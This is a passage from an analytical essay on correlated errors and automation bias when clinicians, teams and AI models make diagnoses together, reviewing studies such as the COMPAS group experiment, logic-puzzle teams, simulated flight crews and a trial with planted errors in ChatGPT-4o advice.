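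A *false confirmation error* occurs when a physician and an AI agree and are both wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues used the term in a 2024 exchange, and *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* agreed that such errors need investigating. Like over-reliance, these errors do not show up in overall accuracy.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, found that working with an AI improved diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians using ordinary resources scored 75% on diagnostic cases, while those working with the AI scored 85% if it gave its opinion first and 82% if they gave theirs first. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either of those two results. These clinicians benefited from following a more accurate AI, but their average scores don't show how many of its errors they would have caught.

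### Condorcet's theorem, and three clinicians who have seen the same answer

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a group. In his jury theorem, voters choose independently between two options, and each voter has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. When each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time in a group of three and 98% in a group of nine. If each voter is right less than half the time, as may happen with a misleading case, a larger group does worse.

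Once a group has seen an AI's output, its members' judgments are no longer independent. Suppose three clinicians, each right 80% of the time on their own, see the answer of an AI that is equally accurate. They would otherwise judge independently, but each switches to the AI's answer in a share *d* of the cases where they disagree with it. For simplicity, the clinicians do not influence one another.

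| *d* | How often all three agree with the AI | How often that unanimous answer is right | How often the majority of the three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 99.6% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 97% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 93% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 80% |

At *d* = 0.5, unanimity among three clinicians and an AI is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges, which is right 94% of the time. When the AI is wrong, most of the clinicians also choose the wrong diagnosis in about 65% of cases, compared with 10% if they had not seen the AI's answer.

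A formula for the effective number of votes gives much the same result. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) credits it to Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992):

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of voters and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them. In the example with *d* = 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 between each clinician and the AI and 0.25 between any two clinicians, or 0.375 on average. Four opinions then carry about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) concludes that adding judges to a panel of AI judges cannot increase the independent evidence without limit as long as their errors are positively correlated. The limit is 1/*ρ*, so a team with an average correlation of 0.375 can never be worth more than 2.7 independent opinions, however large it is.

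### How often AI models make the same mistakes

A hospital might hope to solve this problem by asking a second AI. Whether that works depends on how alike the models' errors are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, since two good models that give the same right answer would both be marked wrong.

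In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues corrected for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Across 130 models, the researchers found that mistakes still overlapped more as ability increased when they compared models from different developers, but they could not explain why.

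Later tests have found the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *BioEVAL* (2026) found that high-scoring models tended to get the same bioengineering questions right and the same ones wrong.

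Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how reliable AI models are when they all agree. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from independent voters of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The difficulty of some sentences explained only 7% of the panel's overall shortfall in this dataset, and a finer breakdown left at least two-thirds of the shortfall unexplained in every dataset. However, the correct label was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

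The evidence from medical questions is more mixed. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested panels of three models on 200 radiology questions. All three models chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of the questions, or about 12. A clinician who saw the models agree on those questions would have had no warning that the answer was wrong.

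The earlier study *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) found that single models included the right diagnosis among their top five in 59.0% of cases on average, and groups of three did so in 75.3%. The models must therefore have shared only some of their errors. But the study compared the groups with the average model, and in Kohli's tests the panel did no better than the best model. Combining models is also more likely to help with a list of five diagnoses than with a single answer, because one model can add a diagnosis another has missed without having to outvote it.

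When two models agree, how often they are right can vary considerably with the cases. *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when GPT-4 and Claude 3, both since superseded, agreed on a diagnosis, they were right 91.3% of the time in one dataset and 77.6% in another. The paper calls such agreement a robust validation signal, which seems too strong for the second dataset, where more than one in five of the agreed diagnoses were wrong.

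### How often clinicians and AI systems do

Clinicians and AI systems also share errors, though apparently fewer than AI models share with one another.

*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, a 2021 trial of an older diagnostic system, included a group of physicians who diagnosed written cases without seeing the AI's list of possible diagnoses. They were right in 72.7% of the cases where the list contained the correct diagnosis and in 38.6% of those where it did not. These physicians could not have copied the AI, so the same cases must have been hard for both. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.34 between the physicians' errors and the AI's. In the worked example, that would reduce the reliability of an agreed answer from 94% to 88%.

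Newer language models also tend to miss the same cases as physicians. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 2,133 written cases that physicians had already diagnosed on an online platform. An individual physician listed the correct diagnosis 51% of the time overall, but only 30% to 38% of the time in cases a model had missed, depending on the model. When both were wrong, a physician and a model were less likely to name the same wrong diagnosis than two models were. A physician who has not seen the AI's answer may therefore be a better check on it than another AI, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician. These were selected teaching cases, and the overlap may differ on a ward.

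Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, the AI was right in 77% of cases. The disagreement rates that Berger and colleagues report imply that when a person and the AI decided separately and agreed, they were right about 85% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 88%. When the AI was wrong and one person had correctly disagreed with it, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer was right only 47% of the time. A colleague asked to settle a team's dispute with the AI may therefore make the same mistake as the AI independently.

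People share errors, as machines do. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues found that people's decisions correlated more with other people's than with the AI's in five of the six datasets, including both on skin cancer. An AI can therefore be a better check on a dermatologist than a second dermatologist, if the first hasn't seen the AI's answer. This is part of the argument for rules that accept a decision when a human and an AI have reached it separately.

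A hospital that wanted to measure this itself would need more than 35 cases of agreement. In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection* (2026), a small study of rectal cancer staging, the radiologist and the AI agreed on 35 patients and were right about 33 of them. That is 94%, the same as in the worked example with independent errors. But with so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 98%, which covers almost everything between independence and complete copying.

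Deference to an AI can add to the errors that clinicians and the AI already share. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), eight pathologists reviewed 115 cases with an AI's help and missed a diagnosis 35 times. The AI was also wrong in 19 of those reviews, which all came from six cases with difficulties such as artefacts or awkwardly cut tissue. In four of the six cases, pathologists found the cancer when they read the slide without the AI. Difficult slides probably explain some of the shared misses, but deference seems to have caused others.

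### Where shared errors come from

One source the team and the AI share is the patient's record. If a referral letter gives the wrong date for a scan, both will read that date. In the case of the dizzy woman, two doctors and a machine all read the same short tracing, and even three independent readers could not have seen what it did not record.

Reference material can have the same effect. When Wind and colleagues gave all three models in a panel the same retrieved passages from a radiology reference site, the share of questions on which all three chose the same wrong option went from 5.9% to 6.5%. The difference, about one question in 200, is too small to attribute to the passages, but sharing them did not make the models' errors more independent. Members of a tumour board who privately consult the same language model before the meeting create this problem without knowing it, because their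 opinions appear to be separate.

Clinicians and language models also learn from the same guidelines and textbooks. If a guideline rests on trials that excluded frail patients, a board and an AI may both recommend a treatment that is too harsh for an 85-year-old, and each recommendation will seem to support the other. Zöller and colleagues mention evidence that language models repeat race-based medical claims, and warn that combining the models with physicians could amplify biases they share.

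Some kinds of error may also be more correlated than others. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which used the votes of 28 models on four tasks, therefore lets the degree of dependence differ between good and bad cases. In screening, a radiologist and an AI might raise false alarms about different women but overlook the same faint cancers. Using a single average correlation would then make a "normal" result from both look safer than it is.

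Training labels are the hardest source of shared error to detect. Developers often train image-reading AI on clinicians' labels, so an AI that learns from radiologists' readings can learn to miss what radiologists miss. Testing the AI against more readings of the same kind hides these shared misses, as in the screening data described earlier, and makes the measured error correlation too low. Biopsy results, which were available for the skin-cancer images in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, are a better standard, but they can still leave out cancers that nobody found suspicious.

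## Experiments in which groups decide with an AI

Two experiments gave the same AI advice to groups and to people working alone. Groups over-relied on the AI more than individuals did in one experiment and less in the other. An older experiment with simulated flight crews found no difference. None of the three involved clinicians, so what they suggest about clinical teams depends largely on why their results differ.

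### Predicting reoffending with COMPAS

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, recruited 326 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw a profile of each defendant with eight features, such as age, earlier crimes and the current charge, together with the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that many US states have used to assess this risk. The profiles described real defendants from Florida, so the researchers knew who had reoffended.

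Everyone first practised on eight cases and learned after each one what had happened. COMPAS got five of the eight right, and the average participant did about as well. Then 93 people judged six more cases alone, while the others judged them in 92 groups. Group members talked in a text chat, where each appeared only as an animal avatar. A group could not move on until everyone in it had chosen the same answer. Participants earned a bonus of 40 cents for each correct prediction.

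| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Final answer was correct | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. The researchers drew the six cases from a set in which COMPAS was right only 56.7% of the time. Out of 100 such cases, the groups gained about seven correct answers by rejecting good advice less often, and lost six or seven by accepting bad advice more often.

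Groups were also no better than individuals at telling good advice from bad. Individuals followed correct advice 10 percentage points more often than wrong advice, and groups 8 points more often. Groups followed both kinds of advice more often than individuals did, which would help if the AI were more accurate. If they followed advice at the same rates and the AI were right 90% of the time, groups would give the correct answer in 72% of cases and individuals in 61%, but groups would still accept two-thirds of the AI's errors.

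Some people who gave the same wrong answer as COMPAS would have given it anyway. In a pilot without the AI, participants were right 47.5% of the time and agreed with COMPAS in 42.3% of cases. These figures imply that they were wrong in about 44% of the cases COMPAS got wrong, compared with 53% for individuals and 68% for groups who saw its prediction. The experiment had no groups without the AI, so part of the groups' extra error may come from how strangers settle on an answer in a chat rather than from the AI.

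The comparison between groups and individuals has another weakness. The researchers planned groups of three, but so many people dropped out or stopped responding that 43 of the 92 groups were pairs. Another 22 people waited for a group that never formed and then joined the individual arm. Participants in the two arms had performed similarly on the practice cases, which makes it less likely that these changes distorted the result.

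### How the groups used the advice

An automated message at the top of each chat repeated the AI's prediction, and the chat logs show how this prediction influenced the groups. Many groups began by saying whether they agreed with it. Some members worked out their own view from the profile and cited the AI in support. Others reminded the group of the prediction in case anyone had overlooked it. Some groups never mentioned it.

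Groups also used the AI's prediction to settle disagreements. In a discussion of a man charged with stealing a car, one member thought he might reoffend but was unsure, and another thought he would not. The third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The unsure member then agreed to go along with the others. But in another group, after one member said that the case could go either way and that the machine predicted reoffending, a second objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and that he had committed the first as a juvenile. The other two immediately gave up the AI's answer.

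Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups accept an AI's answer when their members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member feels sure it is wrong. This is similar to Asch's finding that a single dissenter greatly weakened a majority's influence. Their suggestion also implies that a group's protection against a wrong answer depends on whether the person who spots the problem sounds confident.

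A simple calculation suggests that using the AI as a tiebreaker could account for most of the groups' extra reliance. Suppose each member independently accepts wrong advice 53% of the time, as individuals did. A group of three that follows its majority then accepts wrong advice about 54% of the time. A pair that sides with the AI whenever its members disagree accepts it 78% of the time, because the pair rejects the advice only if both members do. With the experiment's mix of pairs and groups of three, this gives an over-reliance rate of 65%, close to the observed 68%. The same calculation for correct advice gives 77%, compared with an observed 76%.

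The match may be partly luck, because real members influence one another and find the same cases difficult. Comparing the pairs with the groups of three would be a better test. Still, the calculation shows that a group can over-rely on an AI more than its members do individually, even if no member trusts the AI more than before. For example, two consultants who disagree about an operation could end up following an AI that neither particularly trusts.

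Individuals, but not groups, were less confident in their answers when they had departed from the AI's advice. On a five-point scale, members of groups that had correctly overruled the AI rated their confidence at 4.09 on average, compared with 3.81 for individuals who did the same, a difference that was barely statistically significant. This greater confidence could help a team stand by a correction. But groups and individuals did not differ significantly in their confidence in wrong answers that matched the AI's, so there was no clear evidence that group discussion made people more cautious about errors they shared with it.

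Afterwards, participants divided the credit for each correct decision, or the responsibility for each wrong one, between themselves, the AI and any teammates. Group members gave the AI a larger share of the credit for correct decisions than individuals did, after adjusting for the number of parties, and took less for themselves. The division of responsibility for wrong decisions did not differ in this way.

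The researchers also examined whether groups with more varied views relied on the AI less. They used each person's earlier predictions to measure how a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge affected that person's judgement. A group counted as diverse if even its two most similar members leaned in different directions. The 13 diverse groups followed the AI in 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the other 79. The diverse groups were not more accurate, and they treated otherwise identical Black and White defendants less equally.

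This is weak evidence for diversity as a safeguard. A group of three counted as diverse only if all three members differed from one another in this way, so most of the diverse groups were probably pairs, and the comparison may partly reflect group size. Chiang and colleagues also caution against overinterpreting it.

### Logic puzzles with a simulated AI

Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found that people in teams relied less on an AI than people working alone. The researchers gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles, such as finding the pair of numbers that did not fit a pattern. The students worked in person, 22 of them alone and the rest in teams of four. For each puzzle, an interface that looked like ChatGPT showed an answer and an explanation that the researchers had written beforehand. They made the first nine answers correct to build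 trust, and six of the last ten wrong.

All participants first had a minute to answer each puzzle alone and say how confident they were. After that, the procedure depended on the arrangement:

- People working alone saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to give a final one.
- AI-first teams saw the AI's answer and then discussed the puzzle for two minutes.
- Team-first teams discussed it for a minute and agreed on an answer. They then saw the AI's answer and had another minute to decide whether to change theirs.

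AI-first teams gave the correct final answer 79% of the time, team-first teams 75% and individuals 69%. The AI was right on 68% of the puzzles. Neither kind of team was significantly more accurate than the AI. The teams' combined lead over individuals was also not statistically significant at the usual threshold, even if one treats every puzzle as a separate observation.

Having four people's answers may explain some of that lead, whether or not the discussion helped. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports an experiment on cancer diagnosis that combined people's separate answers into artificial committees by majority vote. Without any AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and the committees 70.5%. Nobody discussed the cases, so this gain came only from counting votes. The committees would have reached 75.6% if their members' errors had been independent.

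Natali and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that discussion with other people remains the strongest way to improve human performance. In the team-first arrangement, combining the members' separate answers according to their confidence gave an accuracy of 50%. Discussion raised it to 58%, and seeing the AI's answer and discussing it for another minute raised it to 75%. After discussion but before seeing the AI's answer, these teams were less accurate than individuals who had the AI's help, although the people in the two arrangements may have differed in ability.

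Natali and colleagues used a narrower measure of over-reliance than the COMPAS experiment. They counted automation bias only when someone who had been right switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice. Teams did this less often than individuals. Teams and individuals did not differ significantly in the opposite error, which the researchers call conservatism bias: keeping a wrong answer although the AI has given the correct one. Team members nevertheless reported significantly more trust in the AI after the session, so what people said about an AI again did not match how they used it.

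The AI also appeared to help people with low initial scores more than those with high ones, and Natali and colleagues describe it as a performance leveller. Confirming this effect would require a control group, however, because people who score low partly through bad luck usually score higher the next time even without help.

### AI-first against team-first

Team-first teams showed less automation bias than AI-first teams but more conservatism bias, so they were more likely to keep their initial answers, whether right or wrong. Natali and colleagues conjecture that a team that talks first may become fixed in its view through groupthink and then pay too little attention to the AI. Such inattention would be an unwelcome side effect of the procedure the Mainz tumour board followed to keep the AI from dominating its decisions.

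The conjecture is plausible, but the experiment did not test for groupthink. A team may keep its answer because it has found good reasons for it, or because nobody wants to reopen the argument. The time limits may be a simpler explanation. Team-first teams had only one minute to consider the AI's answer, while AI-first teams had two. The paper mentions this difference.

The teams' answers before the AI's input were also measured differently. For team-first teams, this was the answer they had agreed on after discussion. For AI-first teams, it was calculated by combining the members' separate answers, and the team had never discussed or committed to the result. People may find it easier to abandon an answer that nobody has defended aloud, so the two groups' automation and conservatism bias are not strictly comparable.

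The small number of teams is a more basic problem. The paper reports six, but its scores imply seven, three AI-first and four team-first. The AI-first teams got 45 of 57 answers right, only about two more than they would have got at the team-first rate. The AI gave six wrong answers, so the seven teams could have been misled at most 42 times in total. Fewer of these cases could count as automation bias, because the team also had to start with the right answer. One unusually stubborn or well-informed student could have changed the results noticeably.

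In *From Tool to Teammate*, a larger trial of individual clinicians, whether they consulted the AI first or second made no significant difference to their overall scores. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that the AI-first clinicians nevertheless scored 8.9% better on final diagnoses and next steps. That is an advantage for consulting an accurate AI early, but these clinicians had no colleagues to persuade, so the trial cannot show whether a team that has publicly agreed on an answer becomes less willing to change it.

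### A second person in the cockpit

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether two people watching an automated system would catch more of its failures than one. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. The participants were 144 students, not pilots. On a simulated flight, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs.

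The students had to follow a moving target with a joystick, watch several gauges and press a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map. An automated aid announced events and recommended what to do. The students knew the gauges and the map were always right, but the aid could make mistakes. It failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions, which the gauges or map contradicted. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems, which represented a co-pilot's other duties.

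On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six false instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss only about 10%, or 0.6 out of six, so the second student added far less protection than independent errors would predict.

The co-pilots' arithmetic may have distracted them. Another possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share responsibility for a task. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people had to detect brief flashes on a screen, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. Similarly, a nurse and a physician who receive the same sepsis score may each expect the other to notice if it is wrong.

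The researchers also tried to reduce the errors through training. Students who learned about automation bias and the mistakes it causes followed, on average, 2.59 of the six false instructions. Those who learned only that they could check the aid followed 3.84, and those who learned that they must check it followed 3.31. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect, and none of these measures reduced the number of missed events.

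Mosier and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, found that automation bias persisted in professional aircrews, and that neither training nor display prompts helped. After a false engine-fire warning, the crews also remembered confirming signs that were never there, as single pilots had in earlier research. The simulation shows that professional crews are susceptible to automation errors. But according to Skitka, it had no matching group of solo pilots, so it doesn't show whether a second pilot reduces those errors.

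### When an AI takes part in the discussion

*Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) made the AI a member of the group with an equal vote, whereas in the experiments above the AI gave its advice and then took no further part. Ten pairs of English teachers in China each worked with an AI to rank three student essays. Everyone, including the AI, first ranked the essays alone and then explained their ranking to the others. The AI spoke through a synthetic voice and could ask and answer questions, but a researcher secretly chose when it spoke and which prepared type of response it gave.

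The teachers valued the AI's opinion but treated the AI as a secondary member of the group, partly because it could not follow the progress of a discussion or build on their arguments. Current language models can respond to objections and revise their case, so they may have more influence in a meeting than the scripted system had. The study was qualitative and focused on how teachers worked with the AI, so it provides no rate of over-reliance.

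Zheng and colleagues describe earlier research by Foster and Coovert, in which a simulated agent's recommendations influenced student groups' decisions whether or not the recommendations were true. They also describe a project by Yang and colleagues that brought an AI into clinicians' meetings by placing its predictions in the corners of the slides. The clinicians accepted this unobtrusive design, but we can infer little from that about how often they would notice a wrong prediction in a meeting.

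More recent experiments have looked at groups with several AIs. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and language-model agents communicated in pairs over 40 rounds until the group settled on a shared description. Participants were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they thought was an AI than from one they thought was human, but this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group. The study concerns whose wording spreads, not whether people accept a wrong diagnosis. A tumour board that consults one AI would also resemble the groups with few agents, where people were most reluctant.

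*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied human teams that answered questions with help from two AIs. When the AIs agreed, teams switched to the AIs' answer more readily, rejected correct advice less often and became more accurate. When the AIs disagreed, teams kept their own answers more often and rejected more correct advice. Agreement between the AIs was a useful signal in this experiment because the answer they agreed on was usually right.

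### Why the results differ

The three experiments that compared groups with individuals differed in almost every respect that might matter.

| | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues | Skitka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 groups of two or three; 93 individuals | Six or seven teams of four; 22 individuals | 48 pairs; 48 individuals |
| Task | Predicting reoffending | Logic puzzles | Monitoring a simulated flight |
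| Accuracy of the advice | 57% | 68% | Mostly right, with 12 planned errors |
| Own answer before the advice | No | Yes | No |
| Communication | Anonymous text chat | In person | In person |
| Groups' reliance on wrong advice, compared with individuals' | Higher | Lower | About the same |

Some of the conflict may come from how the studies measure reliance on the AI. Suppose everyone in a group would have wrongly predicted reoffending without the AI, and the AI makes the same error. Chiang and colleagues would count this as over-reliance because the group's final answer matches the AI's error, but Natali and colleagues would not count it as automation bias because nobody gave up a correct answer. A group can do well on one measure and badly on the other, especially if its members make the same mistakes as the AI.

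The tasks also give groups different chances to correct an error. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can usually show the others why the answer is right, but nobody can prove in a chat that a particular defendant will not reoffend. When members cannot settle a disagreement by argument, the AI's answer becomes an attractive way to end it. In Chiang and colleagues' pilot, at least a fifth of people disagreed with the majority on 80% of the cases.

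Clinical decisions include both kinds of problem. A radiologist can show colleagues a fracture that an AI missed, but a tumour board cannot demonstrate how an 84-year-old would cope with chemotherapy. If differences between tasks explain the conflicting results, discussion should protect teams better in the first case than in the second. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which tested advice from panels of AIs, individuals' reliance also varied with the task.

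Recording individual answers first probably matters too. In Natali and colleagues' experiment, four people had formed a view before any of them saw the AI's answer, so only one of them had to be right and able to explain why. In the COMPAS experiment, everyone saw the AI's prediction along with the profile, so it could influence them all before they talked. Yet participants working alone in the puzzle experiment had also answered first. A prior answer can therefore explain the lower automation bias in teams only if it helps more when there are colleagues to share it with. That seems reasonable, but neither experiment tested it.

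The effect of the chat is harder to predict. Deutsch and Gerard found that anonymity reduces conformity, so strangers behind avatars should have felt freer to object than classmates around a table. But a 40-cent bonus gave the strangers little reason to keep arguing, and they could not proceed until they agreed. The groups in the COMPAS experiment may have followed the AI partly because that was the quickest way to finish.

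The AI's accuracy does not convincingly explain the difference. The puzzle AI was more accurate than COMPAS and started with nine correct answers in a row, which should have encouraged people to trust it. Yet the teams in Natali and colleagues' study showed less automation bias than individuals who had seen the same answers.

The COMPAS result deserves more weight than the puzzle result on size alone. It comes from 92 groups and a preregistered comparison, and the difference in over-reliance was large. It is good evidence that groups can over-rely on an AI more than individuals do, but much weaker evidence that they usually do, because it comes from one task, one rather inaccurate AI and one way of reaching agreement.

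### From lay groups to clinical teams

Clinicians know far more about their cases than online workers know about reoffending, which should help them recognise bad advice. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports an MIT study in which non-experts tended to accept wrong diagnostic advice from an AI, while clinicians were more likely to notice the mistakes. But in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which used tutoring tasks, even practising tutors gave the wrong answer in 66% of cases when the AI's label was wrong, compared with 76% for online participants. Both studies concern individuals, and it is uncertain how much of experts' advantage remains in a meeting where not everyone is an expert on the question.

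The lay groups also had no real hierarchy. An online worker who rejects a stranger's opinion will never meet that person again, so the experiments do not test the pressure on clinicians not to contradict a senior colleague who has endorsed the AI's answer. But clinicians have patients to protect and may have to justify a mistake, which gives them stronger reasons to object than online workers have. These experiments cannot show which influence is greater.

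These experiments also cannot show whether an AI draws attention away from something that only one member knows, because everyone in a COMPAS group saw the same profile and everyone in a puzzle team saw the same puzzle. Testing this would require giving different facts to different members, as the hidden-profile studies did.

Another difference is that COMPAS was wrong in more than four cases out of ten, and participants had seen it fail during practice. A hospital may use a system that makes far fewer mistakes, so its staff get less practice at catching them and have more reason to stop looking. The flight simulation is closer to this situation, and having a second crew member gave no measurable protection there.

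Lay groups are more informative about processes that do not depend on expertise or rank. A group can use an AI as a tiebreaker whenever its members disagree, are under pressure to agree and can all see the AI's answer. Clinical meetings can easily meet all three conditions. In the screening study by Lehnen and colleagues, for example, radiologists saw the AI's result during the consensus meeting, when they had to settle doubtful cases.

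## Experiments on single clinicians who receive wrong or confirming AI advice

Many experiments have tested how clinicians use an AI's advice, but only one person at a time. They matter for teams because a team can correct an AI's error only if at least one member arrives with the right answer or finds it during the discussion. The experiments measure how often clinicians still give the right answer after receiving wrong advice, and how sure they feel afterwards.

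### A language model with planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model since superseded, alongside their usual references.

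Half of the physicians received the model's six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of them. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, but the results cover 44.

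Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the single most likely diagnosis, the two groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively.

The reasoning score depended heavily on which diagnosis the physician named as likeliest. According to the registration, naming the most accurate diagnosis earned 18 points, and a reasonable alternative earned 9. Each plausible diagnosis on the physician's list of three, each correct finding and each next step earned at most one point. A physician who adopted a wrong diagnosis therefore lost much of the score for that case, even if she correctly listed the evidence against it.

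The 14-point difference probably understates the harm from a wrong recommendation, because three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups. If the whole difference came from the other three, physicians lost about 28 points on those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

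One objection is that inaccurate information from any source can make diagnoses worse. The physicians might have reacted the same way to a misleading referral letter, so the effect may not be specific to AI. The trial cannot rule this out, because it compared right AI advice with wrong AI advice and had no group advised by another source.

To decide between the two readings, researchers would have to give some physicians identical wrong recommendations but attribute them to a senior colleague or a reference book. They would also need a group that received no advice, to measure how often physicians make these errors unaided. The objection would hold if accuracy fell equally whatever the source. If accuracy fell further when the advice came from an AI, the difference would be automation bias in the strict sense.

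*Do as AI say* (2021) used much of this design. Physicians read chest X-rays with advice, some of which was wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labelled as human or AI, which supports the objection. But the experiment used only eight cases and predates conversational language models.

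A wrong suggestion can greatly reduce diagnostic accuracy, and researchers do not always attribute this to automation bias. In the eye-tracking experiment *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, 19 participants diagnosed 12 cases that came with a suggested diagnosis. They were right 57% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was not, which the researchers called confirmation bias. When participants overcame a wrong suggestion, they spent an average of 6.3 seconds on the information that pointed to the right diagnosis, compared with 4.0 seconds when they agreed with a correct suggestion. Rejecting bad advice seems to require a longer look at the evidence, which a crowded meeting agenda may not allow.

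Experiments that compare AI advice with human advice have to keep the wording the same, because a language model usually supplies an argument along with its answer. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of explanations on 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. The explanations improved decisions when the algorithm was right and made them worse when it was wrong. A long, fluent ChatGPT recommendation might therefore mislead physicians more than a colleague's brief note, even if they do not trust machines more than people.

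An experiment can also compare AI advice with a test result instead of a colleague's advice. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians a diagnostic signal about possible urinary infections. They presented it to some as an AI's prediction and to others as the result of an equally accurate dipstick test. An experiment like Qazi's could use this method.

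If wrong advice is equally harmful from any source, a surgeon who repeats an AI's error misleads her colleagues about as much as the AI would. But if labelling advice as AI-generated makes it more persuasive, a colleague who objects has to overcome the AI's authority as well as the error.

Evidence from a working clinic is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians saw patients with the help of a chatbot. The researchers could tell these physicians' notes from those of physicians without the chatbot little better than chance, and concluded that the physicians had not simply copied its assessments. However, the notes would also look alike if the chatbot was usually right, so the result does not show what physicians do when it is wrong.

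### A wrong label against the outcomes of 60 patients

Qazi's physicians had to find the AI's errors by reasoning about each case. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI's error if patient outcomes repeatedly contradicted the AI. In two online experiments, 223 physicians treated fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as hardly sensitive. The classification was meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

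| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Share treated, "highly sensitive" / "hardly sensitive" | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating (0–100) | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating, "highly sensitive" / "hardly sensitive" | 69.5 / 51 | 67.6 / 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from almost half of the patients with the unfavourable label. In the second, they came to believe that a useless drug worked, and that it worked better in the patients the AI had picked out.

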